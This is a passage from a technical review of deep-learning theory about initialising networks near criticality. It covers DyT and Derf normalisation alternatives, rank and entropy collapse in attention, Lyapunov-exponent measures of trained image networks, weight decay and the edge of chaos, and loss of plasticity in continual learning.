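According to the two formulas, making a transformer four times as deep multiplies the growth by at most four with normalisation, since ζ cannot exceed 1, but squares it with DyT or Derf. Doubling all the starting weights in the branches leaves ζ unchanged, because A and V increase by the same factor, but makes the DyT or Derf exponent, √(B/λ), four times as large. That exponent is also proportional to a, so a small value of a can limit gradient growth, though a deeper network needs a smaller value.

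The calculation assumes that attention weights all positions equally and that all pairs of positions are equally similar. Even so, for CIFAR-100 images in a 128-block vision transformer, the predicted gradient growth in the middle and later blocks was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured value.

Alekseev then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 for 10 to 20 epochs in most runs, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Derf networks learned more slowly as depth increased and failed beyond a certain depth, which was greater for smaller a. The Pre-Norm networks learned at about the same speed at every depth tested. When he multiplied the starting weights of a 12-block network by up to 4, Derf networks with a large a became unstable, while the Pre-Norm network stayed stable throughout. At 12 blocks, a longer warm-up helped the Derf networks with a large a, and a lower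 learning rate helped more. Networks that started with a as small as 0.1 learned slowly.

These results are consistent with the theory, but each setting had only one short run, and the tests of depth and weight scale used a fixed learning rate. They show that Derf needs more careful tuning than layer normalisation, though the deeper Derf networks might have trained at a learning rate chosen for them.

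Among the designs in this section, DyT and Derf are the clearest examples of networks that can train away from criticality. Their gradients grow faster than any power of depth, but at moderate depth and with a suitable value of a, the total growth is too small to disrupt training.

In *Geometry, Not Statistics*, Zaied (2026) uses another bounded function, Sx/√(W² + x²), with a trainable height S and width W. His analysis of plain networks shows that the forward signal can settle at a stable size without the gradients being critical, as happens for tanh with zero biases and σ_w² above 1. In an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, replacing only batch normalisation gave 80.4 per cent accuracy, compared with about 80.7 for the original. Replacing the ReLUs with a related function as well raised it to 83.0. This network is a weak test of whether the starting scale matters, because it has skip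 connections and only 18 layers.

### How starting weights make attention fail

Attention adds another scale to set at initialisation, that of the query and key weights. For each position in a text, or token, attention compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of all T tokens, which gives each token a score. It then averages over the tokens, weighting each one in proportion to the exponential of its score. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated how random query and key weights affect this average when T is very large.

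If the scores have a small standard deviation s, every token gets nearly the same weight. All outputs are then close to the same average, and the tokens become alike, which is called rank collapse. If s is large, a few tokens receive almost all the weight, and the random starting weights decide which ones. This is entropy collapse. For unrelated tokens, the change happens at

s = √(2 ln T)

or about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. At this point the exponential of the largest score is about as large as the expected sum over all T tokens. In a sequence of finite length the change is gradual and begins at around half this value.

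Skip connections can prevent rank collapse because they carry each token's own signal past the averaging, but they cannot prevent entropy collapse, because the attention layer itself remains fixed on arbitrary tokens. The query and key weights therefore have to stay below an upper limit rather than match a critical value, and the skip connections must be strong enough for the network's depth.

Giorlandino and Goldt tested this in Post-Norm language models, trained for one epoch at a single learning rate. With standard query and key weights, s was about 1 per cent of the threshold. A 60-layer model failed with ordinary skip connections but trained when they multiplied the skips around the attention layers by 1.5 or 2, which lowers the branch-to-skip ratio. With s at 1.27 times the threshold, 12-layer models failed at all three skip strengths. According to the theory for long sequences, each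 token in the first layer of such a model attends to only about five others. Because they did not search over learning rates, these failures show that training was slow or unstable at one setting, not that it would fail at every learning rate.

All these models kept layer normalisation, which also protects against entropy collapse. Queries and keys both grow with the signal, so attention scores grow in proportion to its mean square. If nothing limits the input to attention, a growing residual stream can push later layers over the threshold even when the first layer starts well below it. DyT and Derf should avoid this at initialisation, because their outputs stay between −1 and 1.

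Subtracting the average of the values over the sequence from each attention output remedies rank collapse. In preliminary runs, 30-layer models with this change trained in settings where ordinary attention failed. Giorlandino and Goldt recommend combining the change with fully connected layers initialised at the edge of chaos so that signals can travel through unlimited depth.

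## What training does to a network's distance from criticality

The theory of the critical line describes random weights, but training changes the weights from the first step. In batch-normalised networks, one step can even out gradients that differ greatly between layers, and the first few steps often flatten the loss surface. A good starting point for gradient descent may therefore differ from the point where the trained network performs best.

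The 2016 claim is only about initialisation. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* also treats criticality as a property of initialisation, and says that trained networks should not generally be expected to stay near it, because learning a task drives them away. Other researchers argue that networks should remain near criticality as they learn. The evidence for this is mixed, except when a network has to keep learning new tasks.

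### Measuring criticality after training

The formula for χ₁ assumes independent random weights, so it no longer applies once a network has been trained. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, use the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input instead. Its largest singular value, Λ₀, is the factor by which the network stretches a small change to the input in the most sensitive direction. For a network with L layers, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

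λ₀ = (1/L) ln Λ₀

With an exponent λ₀ of 0.1, a 50-layer network enlarges the change it is most sensitive to about 150-fold. Vock and Meisel call a network critical if λ₀ is zero, supercritical (roughly the chaotic phase) if it is positive, and subcritical (roughly the ordered phase) if it is negative.

If every layer stretched all directions equally, λ₀ would be half of ln χ₁, since χ₁ concerns squared distances. Random layers stretch some directions more than others, so λ₀ can be positive even on the critical line, where χ₁ = 1. For example, λ₀ is about 0.18 on that line in a very wide linear network with nine Gaussian layers of equal width. The gap between λ₀ and half of ln χ₁ shrinks with depth and nearly disappears if the network has only a few outputs.

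### Eighty image networks

Vock and Meisel measured λ₀ in 80 pretrained ImageNet models, including convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, and found that all were supercritical. Over the decade in which these models appeared, accuracy rose and the exponent fell, with a rank correlation of −0.46. More accurate models generally had exponents closer to zero.

Deeper networks tend to be more accurate, and dividing by L gives them smaller exponents. Vock and Meisel therefore also tested Λ₀ without the division, and it was again lower in the more accurate models. In a regression, λ₀ and a second measure, based on the ratio of output to input activity, explained 32 to 50 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while the numbers of parameters and modules explained 7 to 20 per cent.

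The correlation is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of model size alone. But newer models differ from older ones in architecture and training method, and either could improve accuracy and separately reduce sensitivity. Every model was supercritical, so the data do not show whether accuracy peaks at λ₀ = 0 or keeps rising as sensitivity falls further. The measurements also come from trained networks, so they do not show how close to criticality a network must start.

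Comparing models of the same architecture removes one of these problems. The library that supplied the models had retrained many of them with a newer recipe, which raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points. Λ₀ fell by a median of 0.27, but the interquartile range of the changes was about 18. The recipe changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show that the lower sensitivity caused the higher accuracy.

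### A loss term that pulls networks to criticality

To test for a causal effect, Vock and Meisel added a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

α(λ_t − λ₀)²

Here λ_t is the target exponent and α sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used a tanh network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 neurons, trained on MNIST from four common initialisations. With cross-entropy alone, the network became supercritical every time. The penalty brought λ₀ close to zero and significantly raised test accuracy for all four initialisations.

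They then varied the penalty's target exponent, λ₀, from −0.2 to 0.2 and its strength from 0.01 to 500. Accuracy was highest near λ₀ = 0, as long as the penalty changed the weights only moderately. This experiment is better evidence for a critical operating point than the survey of 80 models, because it covers both sides of zero and changes the exponent directly.

However, a network with two hidden layers is so shallow that, under the 2016 rule, it could be initialised almost anywhere and still train. The penalty more likely helps as regularisation, by stopping the output from reacting too strongly to small changes in the image. A comparison with well-tuned weight decay would show whether aiming for criticality has any further benefit.

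### A deeper network that did best away from criticality

Vock and Meisel later obtained a different result with a deeper network. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (2026), they replaced the penalty with a homeostatic rule, which keeps each neuron's activity near a set level, much as living neurons regulate theirs. A neuron's activity here is the standard deviation of its output across a batch of images. The rule strengthens a few of the neuron's incoming weights if its activity is below the average activity of the input pixels, and weakens them otherwise.

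Without measuring λ₀ or training on labels, the rule moved all networks that started with very small or very large weights toward λ₀ = 0. Vock and Meisel then combined the rule with SGD in a network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on MNIST. SGD alone made the network increasingly supercritical and gave the highest test accuracy. Adding the rule kept the network closer to criticality, but accuracy fell as the rule's step size increased.

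The implications of this result for initialisation depend on the starting weights, and the paper gives two different ranges for them. It describes the weights as uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 in the model description, but between −0.005 and 0.005 in the caption for this experiment. A uniform distribution between −r and r has variance r²/3, so with 1,000 inputs per neuron the two ranges give σ_w² = 0.83 and 0.0083 respectively.

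The activation function was 1.7159 tanh(0.6666h), whose slope at zero is 1.144. One layer therefore multiplies a small squared signal by

1.144² σ_w² ≈ 1.09 for ±0.05, or 0.011 for ±0.005

With the wider range, the network is equivalent to an ordinary tanh network with σ_w² = 1.09. If its biases are zero, χ₁ is about 1.003 once the signal has settled, so the network starts very close to criticality. With the narrower range, the signal would shrink by a factor of about 70 million between the first and last hidden layers. Plain SGD at the learning rate of 0.001 used here could hardly train such a network.

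The caption therefore probably contains a misprint. If so, the best network started near the critical line and finished away from it. This fits the 2016 claim but not the idea that a network must stay critical. If the narrower range is correct, the experiment is a counterexample to the 2016 claim.

The drop in accuracy doesn't show that criticality itself is harmful. The homeostatic rule ignores the labels, and Vock and Meisel found that its weight changes partly opposed those of SGD. They suggest that their earlier penalty avoided this conflict because it was part of the same loss function as the task objective. Applying that penalty to the nine-layer network would help separate the effect of criticality from that of the rule.

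### Regularisation and the end point of training

Weight decay also influences how close to criticality a network is when training ends. Zhang, Feng and colleagues studied this in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021), using a tanh network with one hidden layer of 784 neurons, trained on Fashion-MNIST. They calculated σ_w² from the hidden weights after every epoch, starting from 0.25, which is in the ordered phase. Under SGD with momentum, σ_w² rose steadily, and test loss was lowest when σ_w² was close to 1, the edge of chaos. The network then moved into the chaotic phase and overfitted.

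The network ended in the chaotic phase without weight decay, at the edge of chaos with a weight decay coefficient of 9 × 10⁻⁵, and in the ordered phase with a coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Test accuracy was best with the coefficient of 9 × 10⁻⁵.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best coefficient from the speed at which the weights grew. In the ordered phase, each step raised σ_w² by an amount proportional to η/(1 − m), where η is the learning rate and m the momentum. Weight decay with coefficient λ lowers it by about

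4ηλσ_w²/(1 − m)

Setting the two equal at σ_w² = 1 cancels η and m, so the required λ depends only on the network and the data. The estimated λ was 5 × 10⁻⁵, a little over half the value that worked best.

The "edge of chaos" means something different here than in the 2016 paper. Zhang and colleagues ask what would happen if the hidden layer's output were fed back into the same layer repeatedly, but the real network uses that layer only once. Signal loss over many layers therefore cannot explain why the edge was best. The edge may be where this network had the right amount of regularisation for this dataset. Repeating the experiment with other datasets would show whether the best σ_w² stays at 1.

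*Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Feng, Zhang and Lai, 2019), an earlier study, also fed the output back in, but used larger networks. Its small fully connected and convolutional networks crossed from order into chaos during training and had their lowest test loss near the crossing. ResNet and DenseNet, two kinds of image network with skip connections, moved the other way, from the chaotic side towards the edge, as their accuracy improved. Some very deep DenseNets stayed chaotic until weight decay and dropout moved them to the edge, which also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

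Training does not consistently move networks toward or away from the edge of chaos. Architecture, regularisation and the length of training all affect where a network ends up, so its final distance from criticality is weak evidence of where it began.

### How long the starting scale leaves a trace

If training erases all trace of the starting scale of the weights, that scale can affect only whether a network trains and how fast. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trace remains. They trained batch-normalised residual networks on CIFAR-10 from starting weights whose size varied 25-fold. The table shows the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales, in percentage points, for a nine-layer network.

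| Training method | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, 0.01, with strong weight decay | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

At the lowest SGD learning rate and a batch size of 128, every starting scale gave at least 99.5 per cent training accuracy, but test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent with the smallest weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed this gap. A standard recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, moderate weight decay and altered copies of the training images, removed the difference and reached 94.2 per cent.

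A model with two weights a and b and the output abx shows why some methods forget faster. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. A step of gradient descent changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, so the difference between their squares becomes

(a² − b²)(1 − η²g²)

With a small learning rate η, this difference stays close to its starting value. It also stops changing once the model fits the data, because g is then close to zero. This may be why the extra epochs had so little effect. Weight decay with coefficient λ multiplies the difference by about 1 − 2ηλ at each step, whether or not the model fits the data.

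Das and colleagues therefore measure the time needed to forget by the accumulated strength of these effects rather than by the number of epochs. For weight decay, this is λ times the sum of all learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the difference in accuracy was still 17.4 points when this quantity was 0.94, but less than 1 point when it was 4.7. For SGD without weight decay, the quantity is the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size. For Adam, it is the sum of the learning rates, which grows much faster than the SGD quantity when the rates are small.

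These results are less informative about criticality than they may seem, because batch normalisation made most of the networks' layers compute the same function at every starting scale. The starting scale mainly changed the effective learning rate, which for SGD varied 625-fold over the 25-fold range of weight sizes. The lasting effect probably came from a learning rate that was too low for large weights, rather than from an ordered or chaotic start.

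A network must also be able to train before the influence of its starting weights can fade. In residual networks with 56 and 110 layers, large starting weights increasingly prevented SGD from fitting even the training data. Das and colleagues conclude that initialisation remains useful for making training possible and stable, but that with enough regularisation it should not have a lasting effect on the result. The same should hold for plain networks if they start close enough to the critical line to train.

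### When the end of one task is the start of the next

In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks, starting each new task with the weights, and therefore the operating point, it had at the end of the previous one. Networks trained this way often become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

Vock and Meisel (2025) trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to distinguish two ImageNet classes. With ordinary training, accuracy declined and the network became strongly supercritical. Their penalty kept λ₀ close to zero and prevented the decline, and so did an existing method that resets little-used neurons. At the same λ₀, both methods gave about the same accuracy. Very strong penalties lowered accuracy slightly, as in the MNIST experiment.

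A network can also drift to the subcritical side. Vock and Meisel repeatedly trained an image generator on images produced by its previous version. After about 25 rounds, λ₀ became negative and the generator produced nearly the same image every time. After 40 rounds, a classifier trained on the generator's images did no better than chance, compared with 94.7 per cent accuracy with the penalty. The negative exponent is partly a description of the failure, since a generator whose output barely depends on its input must have a small Λ₀.

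Keeping λ₀ at zero limits only the most stretched direction, while all the others may still shrink. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) sets a stricter target, that every layer should stretch all directions by a factor close to 1. The paper derives this target from the neural tangent kernel. If the next task is unknown, the network should be able to change its outputs about equally fast in every direction, so the kernel's condition number should be low. The target applies to each layer because, even in a network that preserves distances overall, one layer could expand a direction that another contracts, distorting the signals between them.

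Rosseau and colleagues built this target into AdamO, a version of Adam that also nudges each layer towards equal stretching. In tests with changing tasks, their methods matched or outperformed existing ones. But they describe equal responsiveness as "a prior, not a frozen target", because learning a task means becoming more responsive in the directions that matter for it.

Experiments with recurrent networks support correcting the distance from criticality occasionally rather than controlling it constantly. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, so processing a long sequence is like passing a signal through a deep network. In *Gradient Flossing*, Engelken (2023) pushed many Lyapunov exponents towards zero with a loss based on their squares. The networks had 80 neurons and were trained to combine two inputs from earlier in a sequence, one of them up to 70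 steps back.

Without the correction, accuracy fell to chance at delays of 40 steps or more, even though the networks started at the usual critical weight scale. Correcting the exponents once before training let the networks handle longer delays, but accuracy was still at chance for a delay of 70. A second correction after 500 epochs of training raised it to over 80 per cent. On hard tasks like this, the network had to return to near-criticality at least once during training. But when Engelken applied the correction throughout training, it sometimes made performance worse.
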